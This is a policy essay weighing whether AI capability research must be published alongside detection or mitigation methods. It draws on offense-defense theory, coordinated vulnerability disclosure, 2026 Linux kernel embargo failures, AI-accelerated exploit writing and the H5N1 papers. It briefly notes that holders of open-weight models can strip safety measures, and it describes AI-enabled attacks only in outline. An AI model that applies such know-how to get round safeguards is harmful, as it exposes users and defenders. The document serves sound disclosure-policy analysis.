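# Requiring AI capability papers to publish matching detection or mitigation methods

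## What the requirement would demand and how to judge it

A pairing requirement lets researchers publish or release a dangerous AI capability only alongside something that limits its misuse. Machine learning researchers habitually share papers, code, data and often trained models publicly, so that other scientists can check the work and build on it. But fraudsters, hackers and hostile governments can read the same papers. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Pairing is meant to reduce this hazard while keeping most of the openness.

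A capability paper is one that shows an AI system, or a method using one, doing something new that others could misuse. For example, a paper might present software that copies a person's voice from a short recording. A patient about to lose the ability to speak could use it, but so could a fraudster who phones a company's accounts department and pretends to be the boss. A countermeasure is anything that reduces the harm from misuse. It can be a detection method, which reveals that misuse is happening or that an AI system made an item, such as a program that flags synthetic speech on a phone line. It can also be a mitigation, which makes misuse harder or less damaging. A mitigation doesn't have to use AI. For instance, the accounts department could always hang up and call the boss back on a known number.

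### Four forms of the proposal

In its most literal form, the proposal requires the paper itself to contain a countermeasure. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *It’s Time to Do Something*, which began as a blog post in 2018. They urged peer reviewers to insist that computing papers discuss likely harms as well as benefits. If a paper looked harmful on balance, its authors should also describe technologies or policies that could offset the damage, but they would not have to build anything. Conferences could still publish work that both reviewers and authors thought did more harm than good.

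Researchers rarely go further than that today, and many do less. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, read 54 papers that each introduced an AI agent able to break into computer systems. The authors acknowledged possible misuse by others in 57% of the papers, but they reported a concrete step against it in only 15% and gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers in only 7%. In 91%, they described how they had kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment. Some may have taken precautions against misuse that they did not report. Still, a rule requiring every paper to contain a concrete countermeasure would have stopped most of these papers.

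Another form of the requirement applies to models, and would bar developers from releasing a generator of text, images or speech without a working detector for its output. Since 2023, some researchers have wanted governments to make this a legal requirement. A detector helps against harms that depend on deceiving people about where content came from. It does little against an AI system that finds software flaws, because a break-in works just as well when the victim knows an AI planned it.

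Under a "defenders first" rule, when researchers disclose a weakness matters more than what they disclose. They first tell whoever can fix it, then wait before telling the public. Security researchers already work this way with software makers, and *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that conferences ask authors to give affected companies enough time for a fix before publication. Authors who think such a warning would do more harm than good should explain why and say what else they are doing to reduce the harm. The rule assumes that somebody can act on the warning. A browser's maker can fix a flaw in the browser, but it is much less clear whom researchers should warn about voice cloning.

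The remaining form is structured access, which limits sensitive parts of the work to chosen or checked users. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether commercial services that let customers use a model without seeing its technical details could serve as a template for security. Structured access repairs nothing, so the restriction is itself the mitigation, and it works only as long as whoever controls access chooses users well and the material does not leak.

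These ideas took shape in AI during 2019, while researchers argued over OpenAI's decision to release its text generator GPT-2 in stages. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) tried to move the debate beyond a choice between "open" and "closed" by setting out options for what to release (a paper, code, training data, a trained model, a finished product), when, and to whom. Several of these options resemble pairing. A timed release sets a date that leaves time for mitigation. Under periodic evaluation, researchers withhold the work and reconsider every couple of months, based on progress in mitigation. Ovadya and Whittlestone also list case-by-case access, though they observed that researchers who vetted applicants for their models often relied on improvised web searches.

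They declined to argue for any single rule, and two of the obstacles they described apply directly to pairing. The first, which they called the composition problem, is that two harmless pieces of research can combine into something dangerous, so reviewers who examine one paper at a time may find nothing that calls for a countermeasure. The second, the slow drip problem, is that capabilities often grow by small steps, with no obvious point at which to start requiring a countermeasure.

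Crootof (2019), a lawyer, lists ten factors for publication decisions in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. They include whether there will be time to develop responses before the harm arrives and whether there is any way to limit it. She also did not require a countermeasure for publication. The strict requirement needs a stronger argument than these early sources supplied, because they offered countermeasures only as a consideration.

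### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) gave the fullest early framework for that argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The offense-defense balance is a term from international relations for the relative ease of attacking and defending, and scholars had applied it to weapons such as the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe, who worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, extended it to knowledge by asking whether a given publication helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other readings of the term, including relative spending and the extent of damage. It also argues that the current balance matters less than how a new development shifts it, which applies to publication as well.

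How much publication helps attackers depends largely on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have had the knowledge without it. If they would have discovered it on their own or learned it from one another, publishing does little harm. Researchers still use this argument. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate AI search through public posts, defends its own publication partly by noting that companies already sell such manipulation as a service. However, the team withheld its working templates for generating manipulative content, which suggests that it did not think every would-be manipulator already had them.

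Shevlane and Dafoe exclude a popular variant of the argument, that some other group will soon publish the same result anyway, because if every group reasons like that, every group publishes and the prediction comes true. They advise researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This matters for pairing because a team that waits six months for a detector while its rivals publish mostly delays its own career, whereas a whole field that waits gives defenders six months. This favors a shared rule over individual conscience, although it assumes that the field can hold its members to the rule. Ovadya and Whittlestone had already warned of "defectors" who would gain an edge by ignoring it.

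Attackers also need to be able to use what they read. Some never read scientific papers. Others read them but cannot understand them, or understand them but lack the money and the other skills they need. A publication that contains everything necessary for the harmful act helps attackers far more than one that leaves years of engineering to be done.

Another factor is transferability, which is how easily defensive knowledge turns into an attack, or the reverse. It is awkward for any pairing rule because the countermeasure is published too. A forger with a copy of a detector can discard every draft it flags and send out the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a parallel case in software, where tools that find vulnerabilities for defenders may also find them for intruders. Even a plain warning can create what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard, where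 research draws people to a harmful idea they had not considered. A paper on defending against voice-cloning fraud, for example, can hardly avoid mentioning the fraud.

Together, these factors mean that publication has the most effect on attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle group the "Goldilocks zone". They plot the effect of publication against the attacker's capability as a curve that is low at both ends and high in the middle.

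We can read the height of the curve as the chance that the attacker can use the knowledge multiplied by the chance that the attacker would otherwise lack it. Suppose a lone novice has a 2% chance of making the method work and a 100% chance of not having discovered it, which gives 0.02. A criminal group with a hired programmer might have a 70% chance of success and a 90% chance of lacking the knowledge, which gives 0.63. A state laboratory is certain to be able to use the method but has only a 10% chance of lacking it, so the product falls to 0.10. The figures are invented, but they show why pointing out that an intelligence service could have done the work itself proves little.

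Which attackers a publication helps depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, publishing it can help nearly every skilled attacker. If the publication includes a ready-made tool, it can also help people with almost no expertise. A single AI project can do both, since the insight helps experts who had narrowly missed it, the code helps weaker programmers, and the trained model helps those who could not afford to train one. A countermeasure chosen for one of these groups may not affect the others.

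### What defenders gain

Publication gives defenders little if they already have the knowledge or would soon have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish two benefits to defenders, the technical insight and the warning. A warning is valuable where a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one an attacker will use. It adds little where a technology has one obvious misuse, because everyone already knows about it. Defenders, like attackers, must also be able to understand and apply what they learn.

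The next factor is the resources for finding a solution, meaning how many additional people or organisations will work on the problem because of the disclosure. Advocates of openness usually have this mechanism in mind. The team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, published it partly so that others could prepare defences.

More researchers help only if a solution exists. The weakness may lie in a system's foundations, where superficial changes can't remove it. Even when detection is possible, it may not be enough to stop or deter anyone. Some attacks overwhelm every defence, and Shevlane and Dafoe's starkest example is nuclear engineering. If scientists had published their methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s, more countries could have built bombs, but a centrifuge blueprint would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

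The last factor is how much work it takes to spread the solution. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code once, but a new lock protects only the door it is fitted to, and people have to adopt a new habit one by one. Any advantage these factors give attackers, even a small one, matters more when the possible harm is large.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to apply this assessment to several disclosure strategies instead of only deciding whether to publish. One strategy they mention in passing amounts to voluntary pairing, since researchers can put extra effort into defensive tools and best practice and publish those more freely than the rest of their work.

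### A flaw without a cheap fix

Their example of the master key shows how the factors can conflict. Many offices, dormitories and apartment blocks use locks that open both to an individual key and to a master key that fits every door. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, showed that anyone with one such lock and its ordinary key could work out the shape of the master key. The attacker uses a metal file to cut test keys from fewer than ten blanks and tries them in the lock, usually fewer than fifty times, learning a little more about the master's shape each time. The attack takes little skill and leaves no evidence.

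Capacity was therefore no barrier, and the Goldilocks zone included even people with little capacity. But counterfactual possession also matters, because many of the people inclined to use the trick could have learned it elsewhere. Blaze's *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), a reply to angry locksmiths, points to internet postings up to 15 years old that explained how to make master keys, and to a long oral tradition among locksmiths and students. This evidence is anecdotal and does not show how many burglars first heard of the method from the newspapers.

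Knowledge of the weakness was badly distributed among defenders. Blaze had heard that the lock trade had known of it for over half a century without warning customers. His paper was a real warning to building managers, though the trade learned almost nothing new from it. The managers' options were limited, since Blaze found "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but few buildings had them, and someone would have had to replace the vulnerable locks by hand, door by door. Transferability was the only easy factor, because advice to divide a building into several smaller master systems doesn't help a burglar.

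The case is also a fair test of the four forms. Blaze's fact sheet listed several defences, so it would have passed a rule requiring the publication to contain a countermeasure, even though most of the vulnerable locks stayed in use. A rule requiring a detector would have blocked publication permanently, because the attack leaves no trace. Blaze did tell defenders first, quietly circulating the details among locksmiths, police and security specialists for some months before he went public. The trade had in effect tried restricting the knowledge to trusted professionals for fifty years, but the secret leaked and the better locks failed in the market.

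Shevlane and Dafoe use the episode to show how costly some defences are compared with a software update. Blaze drew a different lesson, that secrecy had removed the pressure to adopt defences. The two readings are compatible, but they support different rules. Waiting for an affordable fix would have protected people if attackers mostly lacked the method, but would have kept tenants unaware of the risk for longer if attackers mostly had it. Blaze's evidence makes it seem more likely that they had it, and a strict pairing requirement would then have done harm because no cheap countermeasure existed.

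### Why AI may differ from software

Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, software flaws are among the strongest cases for publication. The software's maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users through automatic updates, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it reasonable to publish such flaws once the maker has had time to act. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that operators of critical infrastructure may leave flaws unfixed for years or decades, because the system cannot stop running or because the company that wrote the program has closed.

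They are more pessimistic about AI research. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more for misuse than for protection in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI systems imitate things people do, so their misuse tends to exploit social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the custom of recognising people by their voices, which is useful, very old and impossible to fix with a software update. Telling the public to be more suspicious can also do harm, since people may start to distrust true information along with the false.

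In their view, detection does not save the argument. Developers can train a generator against a detector until the detector no longer catches its output. A detector that works in the laboratory may also be impractical outside it. Screening phone calls for synthetic voices, for example, would mean monitoring private conversations, paying for a lot of computation and interrupting some innocent callers. And the defenders are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers are the people most likely to have found the insight without help.

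This reasoning is persuasive for synthetic voices and text, the cases Shevlane and Dafoe based it on. It is less persuasive when an AI system attacks code, because the software's maker can write a patch. They acknowledged that cases vary and recommended judging strands of research on their merits. Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because anyone can download, run and change their trained parameters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that people who hold the weights can more easily bypass a model's safety measures or retrain it for dangerous uses. A mitigation built into such a model therefore lasts only as long as its users choose not to disable it.

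### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe counted only the effects on deliberate misuse. They set aside how open science contributes to economic growth, further research, international scientific cooperation and public oversight of laboratories. A paper that fares badly in their framework might still deserve publication for those reasons, and they wrote that the framework should be one input to a decision, not the basis for it. They also left out wider disruptions such as unemployment or military instability, and treated accidents only in an appendix.

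A pairing requirement would also leave researchers with the work of producing the countermeasure. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. These counts depend on what the reviews chose to cover, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the field's whole output. Zhang's explanation for the gap is more informative. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against opponents who adapt to it. Building a defence that people can deploy may also take engineering that a university group cannot do. A strict rule would therefore demand defences from researchers who may be equipped only for the easier work of finding attacks, and it would tempt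 them to attach something weak.

Someone would have to judge whether papers met the requirement. Crootof listed the research team, its institution, an independent board, a government and an international body as candidates for weighing risks and benefits. She also described a "pretext problem", in which an organisation exaggerates a danger to keep a commercially valuable result to itself. A pairing requirement would invite that excuse, since a company that preferred not to publish could say that its countermeasure was not ready.

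## Software flaws: telling the maker before the public

Security researchers have more than twenty years of experience with something close to a pairing requirement. When they find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder do what the software should prevent, they normally tell the software's maker first and the public only once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also follow it for flaws they find with AI.

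### From private report to public details

Suppose a researcher finds that an attacker can take control of a phone using a deliberately corrupted photo. She first checks that the flaw is real, often by writing an exploit, a program or file that uses the flaw to break in. She then reports the flaw privately to the phone's maker. This starts the disclosure window, the time between the private report and publication. The maker's engineers reproduce the problem, decide how urgent it is and write a patch. If several organisations have to prepare the patch together, they agree on an embargo, a date before which none of them will discuss the flaw in public.

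The maker then releases the patch along with an advisory, a notice that names the affected versions and tells users what to install. Users are still exposed until they install the patch, and security researchers call the delay between release and installation the patch gap. Even willing users can be slow. In the early 2010s, someone with an ordinary Windows computer had to use 14 separate update mechanisms to keep all its software patched. Finally, the researcher publishes the technical details so that other programmers can avoid the mistake and defenders can look for signs that someone has exploited the flaw.

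Researchers set a deadline because the maker has to pay engineers to fix a flaw, which gives it a reason to delay while the flaw is unknown and costs it nothing. They announce that they will publish after a set period (for many years, usually 90 days), even if no patch exists by then.

The deadline makes this procedure different from a strict pairing requirement. If researchers could publish only alongside a fix, a maker could keep any flaw secret forever by never fixing it. The deadline prevents this, but it also means that some flaws become public while users have no patch.

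### Does publicity make companies fix things?

The deadline is a compromise in an older dispute. Supporters of full disclosure published flaws immediately on open mailing lists, sometimes with a working exploit. They argued that companies fix what embarrasses them, and that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. Their opponents replied that this helped criminals attack people who had no defence yet. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports that most participants in the dispute accept that disclosure leads to more attacks. Supporters of full disclosure rely on this, since the threat of attacks pushes makers to act. The two sides disagree about whether faster patches are worth the extra attacks.

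It is hard to show that disclosure makes patches come faster. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites earlier work by Arora and other colleagues, who compared patch times across two sources of vulnerability data. That earlier team concluded that early disclosure led makers to release patches sooner, and that makers moved faster on flaws disclosed by CERT, a long-established coordination centre. But a 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code plotted the team's data for 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes.

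A simple comparison of public and private reports could mislead. If researchers report the worst flaws privately, and makers fix the worst flaws first, then privately reported flaws will appear to get fixed faster even if publicity speeds up fixes. Theory hasn't settled the matter either, although *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how a public body could influence the speed and quality of a maker's patch by choosing how long to wait before telling the public.

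### Attacks before and after publication

The evidence on attackers is better. Arora and colleagues used recordings from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any connection to them is suspicious. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The team picked 328 known flaws at random from a public database, counted attempts to exploit each one, and found that attackers had tried only 44.

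Their simplest comparison measured how attacks on each flaw changed when it was published or patched. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, relative to flaws that stayed secret. Patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which makes it public at the same moment, added 0.25, but the standard error was 0.20, so the true effect could be zero.

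The size of these effects depends heavily on the method. When the team ran a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, the effect of publication shrank to 0.11, and patching a public flaw appeared to add 0.17 attacks instead of removing any. In a third model, which also accounted for how long ago each event had happened, attacks again fell when a patch for a public flaw came out, then gradually rose. The results from all three methods suggest that attacks increase when a secret flaw becomes public, with or without a patch.

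The timing of attacks is the most relevant result for pairing. When makers published a flaw together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from patches and build their tools sooner. These are plain averages, and flaws published with a patch may differ in other ways from those published without one. The result is not an argument against patches, because honeypots record attempts, and an attempt fails against a patched computer. Users with a patch could protect themselves before the first attack, which users without one often could not do even in 40 days.

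Bilge and Dumitras used data from real computers to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it. Such attacks are hard to count because antivirus software cannot recognise them when they happen. Symantec, the security company where both researchers worked, had records of programs that users had downloaded on 11 million computers since 2008. Bilge and Dumitras took files that antivirus software later identified as exploiting a known flaw, and searched the download records from before the flaw became public for the same files.

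"Before We Knew It", a study of data from 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them were used this way. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, these attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

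The upper figure needs care because Bilge and Dumitras used two different measures, counting downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. They also missed 24 of the 31 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had listed for the period, often because the malicious file changed its form from one victim to the next. And since they studied only flaws that attackers already had, their results can't show how often criminals also know about a flaw that a researcher reports privately.

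Even so, the pattern fits the Goldilocks zone that Shevlane and Dafoe described. A few capable attackers already knew about the flaws and used them sparingly, and disclosure then informed a much larger group that could exploit the flaws but had not found them. Some of the early attackers also seem to have timed their attacks around disclosure. In 2011, attackers sent the file they used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to make the most of it while it still worked.

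*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that went through full disclosure with flaws that went through more limited channels. Full disclosure did not change the total number of attacks, but attacks came earlier and spread to more targets. Early attacks are worse for defenders because fewer users have installed the patch. The effect was stronger when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of busy security staff. That finding is more relevant now that AI systems produce flaw reports in bulk.

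### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the faulty part of a program and little else, so anyone with both versions can compare them to find the change, which often reveals the flaw. If the new version rejects files above a certain size, for example, the old version probably mishandled large files. The comparison is even easier with open-source software, because the developers publish each change to the code, usually with a note explaining it.

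A patch is a countermeasure with high transferability. It protects users who install it, but attackers can also learn from it how to attack users who haven't. Even if the maker leaves the explanation out of the advisory, the patch has to contain the change, and attackers can study that. For a long time, skilled people needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, which gave users time to install the patch first.

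AI has cut into that head start. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand describes comparing versions of React, a popular tool for building websites, from before and after several security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in half an hour. This is one person's account of one piece of software, and Anand has over a decade of experience, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do with AI. But Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, also sees little delay. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes for the team that treating the time from patch to exploit as zero is now a reasonable, if imperfect, approximation.

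AI also makes it more likely that several people find the same flaw. In April, Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing for their orders. He learned that ten people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. That is about one report every four days, not counting people who found the flaw but didn't report it.

How long a flaw should stay private depends partly on how likely attackers are to find it independently. Suppose the chance that some attacker does so is 0.1% a day. Over 90 days the chance is about 9%, which many researchers would accept in return for a careful patch. If the daily chance is 1%, it rises to about 60% over 90 days and is still 26% over 30 days. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones well. At the higher rate, though, a long window would mostly keep the flaw secret from users, because an attacker would probably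 find it before the window ended.

### The Linux embargo of May 2026

Two episodes in the spring of 2026 strained the procedure. Both concerned the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which runs a large share of the world's servers. The kernel's developers work mostly in public. Organisations called distributions, such as Ubuntu and Red Hat, package the kernel and send updates to users, so a fix has to reach the distributions before it can reach most of the people who need it.

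The first flaw, Copy Fail, had been in the kernel for nine years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. A security team found it with an AI scan that took about an hour, according to The Decoder, and a tiny script could give someone with limited access to a machine full control of it. An exploit became public on 29 April. By 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are using.

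As Copy Fail became public, an independent researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, was privately reporting two related flaws, together called Dirty Frag. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim told the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and also sent patches to the networking developers. On 7 May he gave the details and an exploit to a private mailing list for distributions, under an embargo until 12 May. The embargo broke the same day, when someone else published the details of one flaw and an exploit for it. With the distributions' agreement, Kim then published everything.

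Defenders were not ready. On 8 May the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) reported in *Dirty Frag* that the newest kernel releases fixed the first flaw, but no released version fixed the second. The distributions still had to prepare and send out their own updates. In the meantime administrators could switch off the affected parts of the kernel, but they would lose whatever depended on them, including one way of encrypting network traffic. The Decoder reports that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Help Net Security quotes a more cautious statement that Microsoft was seeing limited activity that might involve either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

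People disagree about how the secret got out. According to The Decoder, third parties had independently discovered the same kind of flaw. But SiCk (2026), a pseudonymous programmer who wrote one of the public exploits, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from the public fix, not from a leak inside the embargo. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, quotes a timeline in which SiCk adds that a well-known security researcher had publicly remarked that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail.

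SiCk can speak for only one of the exploits in circulation and had an interest in denying a leak, but the dates support SiCk's account. The fix had been in the public code since 5 May, two days before the distributions received the details under embargo, so anyone who could understand it had a head start on the people who had to protect users. A skilled programmer with a public fix and a hint from an expert could have found the flaw without AI ten years earlier, so Anand's experiment is better evidence of what AI changed.

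In a message quoted in Schaumann (2026), *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Kim explains that the 5 May patch also accidentally made another flaw exploitable, and that this flaw stayed open for about nine days. An older study cited by Bilge and Dumitras found that more than 10% of security patches had bugs of their own. This patch would have satisfied a rule that requires only that a countermeasure exist.

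### Shorter deadlines from 2027

In November 2026 two organisations that report many flaws changed their deadlines. Under Project Zero's "90 + 30" rule, in place since 2021, makers had up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and the team then waited another 30 days so that users could install the patch. Silvanovich announced on 13 November that the team would instead publish a fixed number of days after its report. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later.

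| Deadline | Old rule | New rule | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero: publication, all flaws | 90 days to fix, plus 30 days for installation | 90 days after the report | 13 November 2026 |
| | | 60 days after the report | 2 February 2027 |
| | | 30 days after the report | 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic: publication, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
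| Anthropic: publication, all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic: full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic: turning to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days | 1 January 2027 |

Both organisations give rediscovery as a reason. Project Zero adds that it now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. It can no longer negotiate with the maker over each one, and wants a rule that both sides can automate.

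Project Zero and Anthropic differ on what to do once a patch exists. Project Zero no longer waits an extra 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, holding back the details protects nobody and gives users the false impression that they have time. Users now have only the rest of the 60-day window to install the patch, so a patch released on day 55 leaves them five days before the details appear. Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch, so if a maker patches a serious flaw on day 20, the full details should come out around day 50.

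The better policy depends on who the attackers are. Withholding details won't stop a skilled team with a good model, though it may slow down a novice who can run a published exploit but can't build one from a patch, even with AI. Anthropic's extra month makes sense if there are many such novices, and it will make less sense as models need less guidance.

Anthropic gives makers less time for serious flaws, whereas Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines, because the damage a flaw could do doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the expected harm is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage, which is a good reason to set shorter deadlines for the worst flaws. Part of Project Zero's answer is that it reports only substantial flaws.

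Project Zero is cutting its disclosure window in stages because makers had warned against a sudden change. They mainly worried that unfixed flaws would become public while they were still learning to work faster. They also feared that strict deadlines would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws reported by other people, and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying.

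Both policies allow exceptions. Anthropic will negotiate longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It keeps its seven-day window for flaws already under attack, and the new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. Project Zero will publish early if the maker asks it to or if someone else has already made the details public. It handles flaws under attack separately and has occasionally made exceptions for hardware flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown, which affected computer processors.

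Deadlines alone do not produce patches, as Anthropic's backlog shows. The company admits that some high- and critical-severity flaws it reported to maintainers are past its old 90-day deadline and still not public, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic also hadn't enforced the old deadline, which weakens the pressure a deadline is supposed to create.

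Two of Anthropic's practices may help more. It includes a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible, and it agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. Including a patch or mitigation comes close to literal pairing, since the finder supplies the countermeasure along with the flaw. The maintainer still has to check that the countermeasure works, and the Linux episode is a reason not to treat that check as a formality.

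Project Zero will no longer decide whether a flaw counts as fixed before it publishes. The team will keep track of fixes and tell makers when one falls short, but this won't change the publication date. It had often needed several rounds of messages to agree with a maker on whether a single flaw was fixed, particularly when the code ran on the maker's own servers, where outsiders couldn't see it. If experienced specialists find this hard, a conference reviewer with a few weeks and no access to the system would struggle to do the same for a new AI capability.

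### Why coordinate at all?

The case for embargoes is weaker if attackers can find flaws as easily as defenders. Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects that are receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports, raised this on a security mailing list in April 2026, shortly before the Linux embargo broke. He was inclined to assume that others could easily find any flaw that someone had found with a language model, and to stop pretending that secrecy helped.

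Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how the flaw was found. A small model on a desktop computer might find one flaw, while another might take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a leading model. Only the first is easy for anyone to find. He also argued that AI speeds up reports more than it speeds up secure fixes, and that dropping the embargo doesn't produce a fix any sooner. It turns every report into an emergency, and the constant interruptions slow maintainers down.

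Others have drawn the same conclusion on a larger scale. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for Red Hat, argues that AI's speed should not override the need for a process run by people and based on trust. In an abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency responders to handle disclosure together. She also calls for investment in automated repair, which would address Dahlman's complaint more directly than coordination would.

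Dirty Frag supports both sides to some extent. Five days was too long to expect secrecy once the fix was public. But the embargo also failed partly because of poor coordination, since the distributions heard about the flaw only after the fix had appeared. If they had known before 5 May, they could have had updates ready when the fix came out. Starting an embargo before the fix is public matters more than making it long.

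Some older evidence also supports Dahlman's warning against treating every report as an emergency. In the honeypot recordings of 2002 and 2003, Arora and colleagues saw attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws, though the 14 decoy computers may have missed attacks on the others. The share may be different now. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

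## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Protecting people against a new virus takes longer than patching a software flaw, because a vaccine takes months at best to develop and manufacture. This difference mattered in 2011, when two groups of virologists submitted papers on forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. The virologists argued that their results would help with two countermeasures, watching for dangerous viruses in the wild and preparing vaccines, but other people would have to carry these out.

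The experiments were gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties, in this case a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. The dispute over publishing the papers ended in June 2012, but the US government is still changing its rules on whether to fund such work.

### From submission to publication

H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal, according to the US Congressional Research Service report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had been in close contact with infected poultry. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and scientists did not know whether it could ever do so easily.

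Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced a flu virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of humans. Both groups had money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

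White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the health department, as Ehrlich (2014) recounts in *H5N1*. The department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. This board of experts in biology, law and security had no power to stop publication. On 20 December 2011 it announced its recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board also wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, which would have been a form of structured access.

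Both journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They kept extending the pause until it had lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

Support for removing the details soon weakened. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. On 29 February, Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, announced that the government would ask the board to reconsider.

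The board met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on wild viruses and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. In April the health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

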